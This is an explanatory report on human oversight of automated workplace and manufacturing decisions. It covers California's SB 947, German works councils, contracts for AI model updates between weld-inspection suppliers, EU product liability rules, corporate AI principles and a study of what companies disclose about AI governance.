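California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will apply to decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, including those in warehouses and car plants. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the statute.

An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for such a decision. The term covers any software based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people. If the employer relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

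The reviewer has real power because the employer cannot simply overrule a finding that the score is wrong. But the statute sets no minimum time or training for the review, and it lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner freezes for two hours, and the software gives her a low productivity score. A reviewer who opens the scanner log will find two hours without a scan, which seems to confirm the score. The statute also lists better sources, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses, but it does not require the reviewer to use any of them or require anyone to ask the worker.

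Legislators had considered an earlier, stricter draft that required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That would have made it harder to reuse the scanner log, though the draft allowed the same kinds of evidence.

When an employer has relied primarily on software, it must tell the employee so in a separate written notice at the time of the decision. The notice must include a contact and a statement that a person corroborated the output. The employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used, which might reveal the frozen scanner. But the statute gives her no right to have the employer reconsider, so she may remain dismissed even if she learns why the decision was wrong.

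The statute does not define when reliance is "primary", so the threshold is not yet known. A manager might claim that the score was one of several factors and skip both the review and the notice. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, once someone has shown that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

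The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If the state counted each unlawful dismissal as one violation, a warehouse that unlawfully dismissed 300 people would pay $150,000. That may be less than the cost of reviewing its cases properly over several years. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which could matter more to a large company.

The new law will not protect most ride-hailing drivers in California, because it covers employees and a 2020 ballot measure treats these drivers as independent contractors. A broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered contractors as well as decisions on hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Early drafts of the 2026 bill mentioned "deactivation", the usual word for closing a driver's account. The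 final rules on human review leave it out, but the word still appears in a clause on the burden of proof.

| | GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any individual | People working through platforms | Employees |
| What must a person do? | Take a real part in decisions with serious effects, unless an exception applies | Take the decision to suspend or close an account | Corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision based primarily on software |
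| What does the individual learn? | The main factors and their weight, if software alone decided | Written reasons, even if software only supported the decision | That the employer used software, and on request which of their data it used |
| Can they demand a review? | Yes, where an exception allows the automated decision | Yes, with a reply within two weeks | No |

### What German works councils can negotiate

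German employees can influence the software before their employer uses it to assess them. In companies with at least five permanent employees, staff may elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its ruling has the same force as an agreement.

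The courts apply this rule even when management says the technology is not meant for monitoring. In 1986 the Federal Labour Court applied it to PAISY, a personnel program at Opel that reported individual employees' sick days and unexcused absences. The works council's rights therefore also cover software that only processes data the company already holds.

Works councils also have a say in the guidelines a company uses to select people for hiring, transfer or dismissal. Since 2021 the law has stated that this includes guidelines drawn up with AI. When a council has to assess an AI system, it can call in an expert at the employer's cost without proving that it needs one. The employer must consult the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void. The council usually cannot veto a dismissal, but it can ask where a score came from while there is still time to correct it.

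In 2017 a German company and its works council agreed on a trial of the personnel software Workday, which the company's parent group wanted to use worldwide. The agreement let the company transfer a limited set of data, including names, starting dates, places of work and business contact details. The company also sent salary figures, home addresses, dates of birth and tax numbers. An employee sued, and in May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 because the company had transferred more data than the agreement allowed.

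The sum was small, but the employee could rely on the agreement's precise list in the claim against the company. A general promise to use data responsibly would have been much harder to enforce. The German court also referred the case to the CJEU, which held in December 2024 that works agreements must comply with the GDPR, so a works council cannot waive its colleagues' privacy rights.

A works agreement on the seat-frame supplier's pay software could fill several gaps in the AI Act. It could give the personnel manager at least ten minutes for each recommendation, require her to enter machine breakdowns before the software calculates a score, and let each welder comment before she decides. For 400 employees, ten minutes each would take her about 67 hours a year. The agreement could also ban the company from using the scores for dismissals, so that software bought to set pay is not gradually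 used for other purposes.

Works agreements protect only people in companies that have a works council. Most small firms have none, and self-employed drivers cannot elect one. Negotiation also takes time, which employers may see as a drawback even when it reveals a fault. But a council sees how the software treats the whole workforce, whereas an employee who appeals usually sees only their own case. If scores fell across the night shift, council members would be likely to hear about it from many workers.

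### Consistency and speed, or explanation and appeal?

Employers can reasonably argue that software treats people more consistently than supervisors do. A supervisor may overlook a friend's late arrivals and report those of someone he dislikes, while software applies the same limit to both. The personnel professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had their own preferences when they chose without software. Adding a human reviewer can bring back such preferences.

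Consistent treatment is fair only if the rule and the data are right. If a phone update makes the location signal less reliable, fraud software could wrongly suspect hundreds of honest drivers on the same day. Individual supervisors often make mistakes, but they rarely repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. Appeals help a platform find this kind of fault, since a sudden rise in complaints from drivers with the same phone points to the cause.

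Some cases require a faster decision than others. If a passenger reports an assault, the platform should stop the driver from taking another passenger at once. The directive still requires a person to make that decision, so the platform needs someone on duty at night. This is a modest demand for a company that operates around the clock, and one employee can suspend an account within minutes and leave the full investigation until later. A suspected detour worth €4 is less urgent. The platform can withhold the €4 and let the driver keep working while it asks him what happened.

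Reviews cost money, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). When Newsom vetoed the broader bill in 2025, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to "even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive. That objection is a good reason not to require a notice every time software plans a shift, but a poor one for skipping the review of a dismissal, which happens far less often and harms the employee far more.

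In an invented example, a platform has 100,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. Its software catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,000 honest drivers, or 990 people, so more than half of the 1,890 flagged drivers are innocent. If a review takes half an hour and a reviewer costs €40 an hour, checking every case costs the platform €37,800. If the platform suspends all the flagged drivers while it checks and each earns €100 a day, the honest ones together lose €99,000 for every day they wait. Review would cost less than the honest drivers' lost income across a wide range of error rates, because half an hour of a reviewer's time costs much less than a driver earns in a day.

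If the platform had to pay drivers their average earnings for the days they were wrongly suspended, a ten-day backlog would cost it €990,000. It would probably hire more reviewers or suspend fewer drivers before hearing their side. Dishonest drivers would receive nothing, but the platform would have to prove the fraud.

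## Who is responsible when several companies supply and use the system?

Each company behind an inspection system controls a different part of it, so a fault can get past all of them while each expects another to catch it. The AI Act's duties for providers and deployers most likely do not cover weld inspection, so the companies have to divide oversight by contract. If a bad weld injures someone, product liability law determines who owes compensation. How the companies divide losses among themselves depends mainly on their contracts.

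### What each company can see, change and stop

A software vendor trains the model that scores the welds at the seat-frame supplier's camera station. A machine builder installs the model in a cell with a camera, lamps and a robot arm, and sells the cell to the supplier. The supplier runs the cell and delivers the frames to a carmaker.

| Company | Can see | Can change | Can stop | May wrongly assume |
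|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | Its own tests, and the plant's scores if the contract allows | The model | The release of a new version | The supplier tests each version before using it |
| Machine builder | The camera and lamps during service visits | Lighting, camera settings and the robot's program | The cell, while servicing it | The vendor would notice if the images got worse |
| Supplier | Scores, flagged brackets and its own test samples | The passing score, the samples and the number of inspectors | The line | The vendor has tested the model on welds like these |
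| Carmaker | Delivered frames, complaints and any documents it asks for | Its requirements | Deliveries | The station still works as it did at approval |

Suppose the vendor installs a new version that works better for most customers but gives this supplier's welds higher scores than before. The passing score stays at 90, so the system now flags 100 good brackets a week instead of 199, but it misses six of the 50 bad ones instead of one.

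In four weeks, 24 bad brackets pass the camera instead of four. The change still looks like an improvement to everyone involved, because the vendor hears fewer complaints about false alarms, the inspector has 144 brackets to check instead of 248, and the frames reach the carmaker on time.

The supplier could discover this quickly by running both versions on stored images of 100 bad welds. The old version would catch about 98 and the new one about 88. But the supplier has no reason to run the test if it doesn't know the model has changed.

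Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide for life-science companies, recommends establishing who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act on a problem. At the camera station, the vendor can change the model and the supplier can decide what to do about a fault, but nobody is assigned to check performance after an update.

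### Contract terms that carry oversight from one company to the next

Vendors often update models or change their data sources without telling customers, according to the National Law Review. The supplier may also have no contract with the vendor, because it bought the whole cell from the machine builder. In that case, the builder has to get the necessary rights from the vendor and pass them on to the supplier.

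Notice of updates has to be long enough for every company that needs to act. Suppose the supplier needs two weeks to test a new version and the carmaker needs another four to approve it. If the vendor gives the builder 30 days' notice and the builder takes a week to forward it, 23 days remain for testing and approval that take 42. It would be safer for the vendor to notify the supplier directly and wait for the supplier's consent before installing the update.

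A right to revert lets the supplier return to the previous version before anyone has found the cause of a problem. The vendor can reasonably object that old versions cost money to maintain and may have security holes. As a compromise, the vendor could keep the previous version available for six months and deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model. Someone on every shift should be able to switch versions without the vendor's help.

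Audit rights let the supplier check how the vendor tested a version. Vendors often offer a SOC 2 report instead, in which an auditor assesses controls such as data security. The National Law Review warns that these reports are not designed to assess risks specific to AI. It recommends reassessing AI vendors at least once a year, or every quarter for critical systems. A large vendor is unlikely to let a supplier with 400 employees inspect its offices, but it might agree to provide test results for the supplier's type of weld.

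The vendor should also have to report incidents at other customers' plants. If another factory finds that the new version misses bad welds, the supplier needs to know within a day or so. EU law requires only some of this reporting. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, as Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) explains. An ordinary update that makes a model less accurate is not a security incident, so the contract has to define when the vendor must report it.

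Finally, the supplier needs access to the logs. For each weld, these should include the image, the score, the passing score at the time and the model version. If the vendor stores them, the contract should let the supplier keep a copy after changing vendors.

### Is a model update a process change?

Customers in the car industry often require notice or approval before a supplier changes how it makes a part. The *Guideline for Customer Notifications PCN V5.0* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, allows suppliers to change their processes. But when a change needs notice or approval, they must tell the customer early enough for tests and possible approval by the carmaker.

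IATF 16949, the quality standard for car suppliers, has a section on controlling changes, and carmakers can add their own requirements. *QPG SQA 8.4 R02 Appendix D Daimler CSR*, a document from the parts maker Motherson, lists change control as a subject of Daimler's requirements. Whether a new model version needs approval may therefore depend on the customer.

In *Documents Requiring Submission*, for example, the electronics company Fujitsu asks its suppliers to report changes to inspection methods, standards and control limits. Under such a rule, lowering the passing score from 90 to 85 is clearly a change. A new model with the same passing score is less clear, but it would make sense to treat it as a changed inspection method, because different welds now pass. A quality manager might otherwise see nothing to report, since the supplier still photographs every weld and passes those that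 score at least 90.

A notification rule also fails if the supplier doesn't know about the change. Fujitsu warns of a past "silent change" in which its suppliers' own suppliers changed their purchasing of a double-sided tape. An overnight model update is even harder to notice because it involves no new material to see or touch.

If the carmaker must approve every update, the supplier may have to keep using a version with a known fault. For example, if the vendor releases a version every month and testing and approval take six weeks, the supplier will always be behind. The carmaker could instead approve a test for updates. A new version could go live with only notice to the carmaker if it misses no more of the stored bad welds than the current version and does not flag many more good ones. Any other version would need the carmaker's approval.

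The supplier should not share these test images with the vendor, which could otherwise train the model on them and pass the test without improving on other images. If the carmaker does have to approve a version, it needs the comparison between the old and new versions, because an engineer who receives only a version number has no basis for refusing to sign. A model that keeps learning in the plant would have no separate versions to approve, so the supplier should have the vendor freeze it between tests.

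### Who compensates an injured person?

Suppose a bad bracket breaks in a minor collision and injures a passenger. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), she has to prove that the car was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. She can claim the full amount from either the carmaker or the supplier that made the defective frame, and neither can limit its liability to her by contract. The company that pays can then try to recover money from others that are liable.

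The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs in the plant or in the cloud. But the inspection software never becomes part of the car, so its vendor has not supplied a defective component. The passenger could argue that the software was itself a defective product, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The vendor would probably reply that the bad weld caused her injury. The vendor's liability to her is uncertain, and the carmaker and supplier are easier to sue.

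The rules on updates matter more if the inspection cell itself injures someone. Suppose an update makes the robot arm start moving while a worker is cleaning the camera lens. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software within its control, including updates it authorised another company to supply. The machine builder could therefore be liable for an update it let the vendor install, and the vendor could be liable for supplying a defective component.

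The same applies when a product lacks an update it needs to remain safe, unless supplying or installing the update is beyond the manufacturer's control. If the supplier refuses a safety update and the old version injures a worker, the machine builder may not be liable. This is another reason to separate safety fixes from changes to the weld model, so that the supplier can postpone a model change without missing a safety fix.

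A company can also become liable as a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and putting it back into use. Training an AI system on a company's own data could count as such a modification, according to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*. A supplier that retrains the weld model should therefore get legal advice first.

The injured worker may find it hard to prove what went wrong inside the software. Once her claim is plausible, a court can order the machine builder to disclose relevant evidence. If the builder doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely for the court to presume one. The builder can rebut these presumptions, but that is hard without good records.

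### When do the new liability rules apply?

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, but a correction made it include the day itself, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old rules still apply to earlier products, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new rules. A camera cell from 2025 could come under them after a substantial update.

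As with the Platform Work Directive, each country must first write the rules into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany published its law on 27 October (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026), so at least four countries were ready in time.

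Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as having adopted new product liability laws by early November, and expected many countries to be late. However, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) also lists Lithuania's law as adopted. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the government had said it would meet the deadline.

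Differences in national law could affect software vendors. A German court can order a vendor to disclose its records even if the injured person has sued only the machine builder. A vendor that refuses without a valid reason may face penalties, but the court does not presume that the product was defective, because that presumption applies only to the company being sued.

The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover compensation from a small software company. A machine builder that agrees to this takes on the cost of the software company's mistakes, so it has more reason to insist on audit rights. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allowed such agreements.

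### Who pays when a company loses money?

Nobody was injured when the forecasting software cut the seat-frame supplier's steel order. The directive compensates individuals, and it excludes purely financial losses and damage to property used only for business. The supplier therefore has to rely on its contracts and other national law. The mill can hold the supplier to the minimum order whether a human buyer or software placed the order.

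Suppose the mistake costs the supplier €71,000, made up of €6,000 owed to the mill, €25,000 for express freight and €40,000 in penalties from the carmaker. If the contract limits the software vendor's liability to one year's fee of €30,000, the supplier loses at least €41,000 even if it proves that the vendor was entirely at fault.

Who was at fault depends partly on where the week's data was lost. The carmaker may never have sent it, the supplier's network may have lost it, or the vendor's software may have failed to read it. Even if the carmaker caused the gap, the supplier could argue that the software should not have treated missing data as zero demand. The vendor might reply that the supplier had switched off the warning for incomplete schedules.

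A written promise would help settle the dispute. The National Law Review notes that warranties can attach to marketing claims and contract terms about what an AI system can do. If the vendor promised that its software would detect incomplete schedules, the supplier has a clearer claim than if the contract described it only as "intelligent forecasting".

The cost of recalling cars with bad brackets would also be a commercial loss. The carmaker could seek repayment from the supplier, whose own claim against the machine builder or vendor might be limited to a much smaller amount. A company that accepts unlimited liability to its customer should check what it can recover from its own suppliers.

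### Does the nearest worker get the blame?

People may blame a worker even when the law holds a company liable. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses several well-known accidents to develop her idea of the "moral crumple zone", the operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a partial meltdown worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

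Elish finds a similar pattern in reports on the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where they did more monitoring than flying.

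Elish accepts that operators' actions contributed to the Three Mile Island accident. As a counterexample, she describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, after investigators had spent months looking for the cause. The technicians could detect the fault only through patients' reports of pain. Her cases show how blame can fall on operators, but not how often it does. They also concern public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

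The inspector at the camera station could easily become the person everyone blames. If a bracket breaks, the carmaker will ask who inspected it, and her name is on the shift record. But the new version may have given that weld a score of 93, in which case she never saw it.

The supplier could voluntarily follow the AI Act's rule on giving overseers authority and support, but authority alone may not answer Elish's concern and could make the inspector's position worse. If she may stop the line, a manager can say after an accident that she should have stopped it, even if nothing on her screen gave her a reason to. The Air France pilots had final authority over their aircraft but lacked the practice they needed.

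Product liability law offers some protection against shifting blame in this way. A manufacturer owes an injured person the same compensation even if a third party's mistake contributed to the accident. Courts must also consider how people can be expected to use a machine, and the European Union gives the example of a user who loses concentration. But a court may reduce an injured worker's compensation if she was also at fault. These rules do not prevent an employer from unfairly disciplining an inspector.

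### Records that show who could have acted

An investigator needs to know who signed the form and what each person could see and do at the time. The evidence is spread across the four companies.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Update notices, with dates sent and received | Who knew that the model had changed |
| Test results for the old and new versions | Who knew, or could have found out, that the new one missed more bad welds |
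| Image, score, passing score and model version for each weld | Whether the weld ever reached the inspector |
| The inspector's screen, workload and time per case | Whether she had a realistic chance of seeing the fault |
| A dated list of access rights | Who could change the passing score, revert the model or stop the line |
| The carmaker's approval and the evidence it received | Whether it could judge the change |
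| Earlier warnings and the replies to them | Whether someone raised the problem and managers ignored it |

In the bracket case, the score of 93 would show that the software passed the weld without the inspector's involvement. The notices might show that the vendor told the machine builder about the update, but the builder did not tell the supplier. The supplier would still have to explain why it had no regular test that could reveal the change.

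These records have to last a long time, because an injured person generally has ten years from the car's release onto the market to start a claim under the directive, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear. Ten years of brackets would produce 5.2 million images. At two megabytes each, they would take up 10.4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive, with a second for backup. The vendor's test results are easier to lose, because the vendor may go out of business or delete old versions. The supplier should therefore get a copy of the results before each new version goes live.

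## How far does company practice match stated principles?

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows its own principles on human oversight, because companies publish the principles but rarely the results. Some principles are also so loosely worded that almost any practice would satisfy them.

### What five companies promise

Continental, a German tyre and parts maker, has a *Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that applies at all its sites worldwide. The code covers the company's operations and products, and mentions manufacturing, hiring, promotion and employee monitoring. Under the code, the executive who develops or adopts an AI system is its "AI Owner", and should make sure that people can change the system's behaviour to prevent harm and that someone monitors it and reviews it periodically. AI Owners should also require vendors to apply the code's guidelines before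 Continental buys their AI.

Continental says in its introduction to the code that AI-based decisions "must always be nondiscriminatory", but it calls the guidelines "non-binding", though they may later form the basis of a binding policy. An AI Owner who never reviews a system therefore breaks no binding rule unless the law or another company policy requires the review.

Mercedes-Benz adopted four AI principles in 2019: responsible use, explainability, privacy, and safety and reliability. According to the company's *Handling of AI*, they apply "always and everywhere", including on the production line. The company also wrote them into its integrity code, which probably gives them more weight than Continental's recommendations.

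Mercedes-Benz's *KI Principles*, last updated in October 2025, states that "Humans remain in control". This sentence follows a list of questions to answer before using AI, such as whether the technology will make a process faster and whether the data are representative. The principle promises human-in-command oversight. People decide whether to install a weld-inspection system, for example, but the principle does not entitle an inspector to overrule it.

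BMW Group promises "appropriate human monitoring" of AI decisions in its *Seven principles for AI* (2020). It also says it "considers possible ways" for people to overrule those decisions, which does not commit it to adopting any. The same announcement describes software that evaluates pictures of components "without human intervention" after employees have taken and marked the training pictures. At BMW's plant in Dingolfing, software compares each car's model badge with the order and notifies the final inspection team if they differ.

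Neither use breaks BMW's principle, because the company decides what monitoring is appropriate. Light monitoring is reasonable for a badge, since a wrong one injures nobody and the buyer will probably notice it. But the same wording would allow equally light monitoring of welds.

Uber's six AI principles cover matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but none mentions human oversight. In its *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025 Europe* (2025), however, the company promises human oversight of "high-impact systems" throughout their life. Uber also names more responsible bodies than the other four companies. Its AI Law & Ethics Council oversees AI governance, its Office of Responsible AI carries out objectives approved by the council, and data scientists on another team test for unfair effects.

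| Company | What the principles cover | Promise about human control | Who is responsible | Results published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | AI products | A human arbiter for decisions that affect people | Nobody named | None |
| Continental | Products and internal uses at all sites | People can change the AI's behaviour | The executive who develops or adopts the system | None |
| Mercedes-Benz | All uses in the company | People assess a system before using it | Nobody named | None |
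| BMW | All uses in the company | Appropriate monitoring, with ways to overrule under consideration | A central AI team supports ethical use | Examples of use, but no override rates |
| Uber | The whole platform | None in the six principles, but promised in its transparency reports | A council and a dedicated office | A favourable quotation from an outside review |

ORCAA, a firm that audits algorithms, conducted the outside review of Uber. In the passage Uber quotes, ORCAA praises the company's governance structure for defining risk broadly and having a clear process for accountability. A good structure makes it more likely that someone will look into a wrongly suspended account, but the quotation doesn't cover how often anyone does.

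### Does Bosch contradict itself?

In its *AI code of ethics*, published in February 2020, the German parts maker Bosch says humans should be "the ultimate arbiter" of any AI-based decision. One of the company's own examples, an emergency braking system, seems to break this rule. Engineers set the system's parameters during development, and the software then decides whether to brake. Bosch acknowledges that nobody can intervene in that decision. Engineers test afterwards whether the system stayed within its parameters, and adjust them if necessary.

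Bosch calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", which usually means a person is watching and can step in. *In brief*, Bosch's summary of the code, defines all three common terms differently from the European Commission's guidelines.

| Bosch's term | What Bosch means by it | Closest usual term |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-command | The AI is only a tool, and people decide when and how to use its results | Human-in-the-loop |
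| Human-in-the-loop | The AI decides, but people can influence or change its decisions | Human-on-the-loop |
| Human-on-the-loop | People set the parameters beforehand and check the results afterwards | Human-in-command |

The differences could mislead a customer. A factory manager who buys a machine with a "human on the loop" might assign someone to watch it and then find that this person cannot stop a decision.

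Bosch says people keep control under all three approaches, so by "arbiter" it seems to mean someone who chooses the rules the software follows and changes them when they work badly. The code is consistent under that meaning, but it would contradict itself if an arbiter had to be able to settle each case, since no person decides whether the car brakes.

For emergency braking, human control over the rules is also more useful than human approval of each decision. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the second a driver might need to approve the braking, whereas engineers have months to decide how certain the software must be before it brakes. Requiring more certainty makes the car less likely to brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags, but more likely to brake too late.

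Even so, "arbiter" is a poor word for this role, because an arbiter considers a particular case and can decide it either way. If the parameters allowed the brake to engage for the plastic bag, engineers who check whether it stayed within them will find that it did. They also need to ask whether the parameters were right.

The original German is easier to reconcile with the braking example. Bosch (2020) says AI should not decide about people without a "menschliche Kontrollinstanz", roughly a human supervisory authority. Such an authority could set rules and check results without ruling on each case. The principle also concerns decisions about people, such as whom to hire, whereas emergency braking is arguably a decision about the car, even though it affects people.

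In the summary of the code, Bosch's version of human-on-the-loop lets people affected by a decision appeal for a review, a safeguard missing from the braking example. If the decision is reversible, the reviewer can act as an arbiter, for example by granting a welder a pay rise that software had refused. After a collision, a review can only improve the parameters for next time.

A more serious weakness than the code's wording is that it does not limit human-on-the-loop to decisions that are too fast for people. An employer could let software set everyone's pay within fixed parameters, offer an appeal, and claim to meet the standard, even though a manager would have had weeks to examine each case. Bosch could fix this by allowing software to decide alone only when waiting for a person would do more harm than a wrong decision.

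It is also unclear whether Bosch's code covers much of factory work. Bosch describes its guidelines as governing AI in its intelligent products, which would not obviously include software it bought to plan its own shifts. Continental's code clearly covers such uses.

### What do almost 3,000 companies disclose?

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined what 2,972 companies in 11 sectors disclose about AI. It found that companies report strategies and board oversight far more often than arrangements for overseeing the systems themselves.

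| What companies report having | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A way to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
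| A formal register of their AI models | 2.7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

One page of the study gives 28.7 per cent for framework adherence. This appears to be a misprint, because the text beside it describes nearly nine in ten companies as having no framework.

About 369 companies reported a human-oversight policy. An impact assessment examines the harm a system could do, so a company that has done one should have a better idea of where it needs human oversight. Yet of the 836 companies that reported an assessment, only 28.7 per cent, or about 240, also reported an oversight policy. Among the other 2,136 companies, the share was about 6 per cent. Assessments may lead companies to adopt oversight policies, but the difference may also arise because some companies publish more about everything they do.

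In a study by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 9.7 per cent of industrial companies reported following a governance framework, compared with 26.6 per cent of information technology companies. The industrial figure excludes carmakers and parts makers, which the study groups with retailers and clothing companies as "consumer discretionary". The study gives no separate results for the 50 to 57 carmakers and parts makers in its sample, and in a group that small, one company would change a percentage by about two points.

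### How the study worked, and what silence means

A large language model read the companies' public documents, such as annual reports, governance web pages and privacy policies. It filled in a questionnaire only where a company had stated something explicitly, and put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field. Analysts then spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also correct or add to their entries, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO thank 14 companies for sharing their practices.

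The description of the method gives no error rate for the language model. Even a small error rate could matter, because so few companies disclose an oversight policy. If the model wrongly credited 2 per cent of the roughly 2,600 companies that disclose none, about 50 of the 369 companies counted as having a policy would be false positives.

The researchers gave more places in the sample to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. They also balanced the sample between developed and emerging markets and added companies that investors had nominated. The results therefore describe large listed companies better than small suppliers, which may well disclose less. In the sample, 16.4 per cent of companies worth at least $50 billion reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 per cent of those worth less than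 $2 billion.

The other 87.6 per cent of companies either did not mention a human-oversight policy or said they had none. A carmaker may have a strict rule in its factory manual that lets inspectors overrule the camera, but see no reason to put the rule in its annual report. If the model read the documents correctly, at least 12.4 per cent of these companies have a policy. The share with effective oversight could be higher or lower, because some companies oversee AI well without publishing a policy and others publish one that nobody follows.

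People repeating the findings can easily confuse not reporting an assessment with not conducting one. Fowler (2026), the foundation's director of responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72 per cent of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The foundation's own study found only that 72 per cent do not report any, and it notes that missing disclosure does not confirm inaction.

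### Looking inside companies

A court case can reveal more than a company's public documents, because a company that stays silent may lose the case. Uber lost to three drivers in Amsterdam because it could not show how its employees had influenced the decisions to close their accounts. The ruling is better evidence of a gap between principle and practice than an omission from an annual report, though it covers only those three drivers and decisions made before 2021.

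Uber now describes a fuller procedure for suspected GPS spoofing, which means making a driver's phone report a false location. If a phone seems to jump across the city, the software may flag the driver. A review team receives an explanation of what triggered the flag and decides whether to restrict the account. Uber then informs the driver, who can submit evidence if they think there is a mistake. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026 United States* (2026) describes the same steps.

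This is better than closing an account without giving details. But in Uber's description, the team receives the driver's evidence only after it has decided. In the tunnel case, the team would have an accurate explanation of the flag but wouldn't know that the driver had been in a tunnel. Uber's description also omits the share of flags that the team rejects.

Companies can also check a system before they launch it. Uber's *Scaling Responsible AI* says the company has built governance checks into the documents its engineers write when they plan a product. Such a check could reveal that nobody has designed a way for drivers to appeal, but it can't detect problems that arise later, such as reviewers having two minutes per case a year after the launch.

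People who work with these systems may also notice problems that a company's principles don't mention. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed wanted clearer guidance on overrides, and more than a quarter of managers in the OECD's survey worried about unclear accountability.

### Which explanations for the gap hold up?

Companies that make very large numbers of decisions have a good reason not to review each one. Uber argues that its platform needs algorithms to work at its present scale of more than 1.5 million trips an hour. If a person spent ten seconds on each trip, Uber would need about 4,200 people working at all times. This scale explains why nobody approves individual matches between drivers and passengers, but it is a weak excuse for poor review of account closures, which are much rarer and do far more harm.

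Unclear ownership probably explains more of the gap between principles and practice. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that only 15.4 per cent of companies reported being able to trace the ethical impacts of their AI to a responsible person or organisation. They also found that companies often build AI governance on existing data protection roles. A data protection officer may know who can see a welder's productivity score, but not whether the score measures his work fairly.

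Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in South-East Asia, says in *Harnessing AI for public good* that each type of AI risk closely matches one of its existing risk teams, so it formed a task force from those teams. This gives each risk to people who understand it, but someone still has to deal with problems that don't clearly belong to one team, such as a faulty location signal that looks like fraud to one team and a software fault to another.

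Naming an owner is not enough if that person has a reason to overlook problems. Continental's AI Owner may be the executive who adopted the system and expects it to save money. A quality manager who doesn't benefit from the saving would be better suited to decide how many welds the plant should test after they pass the camera inspection.

Vague definitions of human oversight make it hard to measure how far practice matches principle. The study examined whether companies had a policy to ensure human oversight, but its headline figure does not distinguish between policies by what they let the human do. A company that requires a person to approve every dismissal and one where a person sets the system's parameters once a year could both count as having a policy.

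The researchers at Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also use "human-in-the-loop" loosely. They call their own checks "human-in-the-loop quality assurance", but spot-checking a tenth of the sample could leave about 2,700 companies' entries without an analyst's review. Most people would call this sampling, and it may have been a sensible way to check so many documents, but a reader who saw only the label would expect analysts to have reviewed more of the entries.

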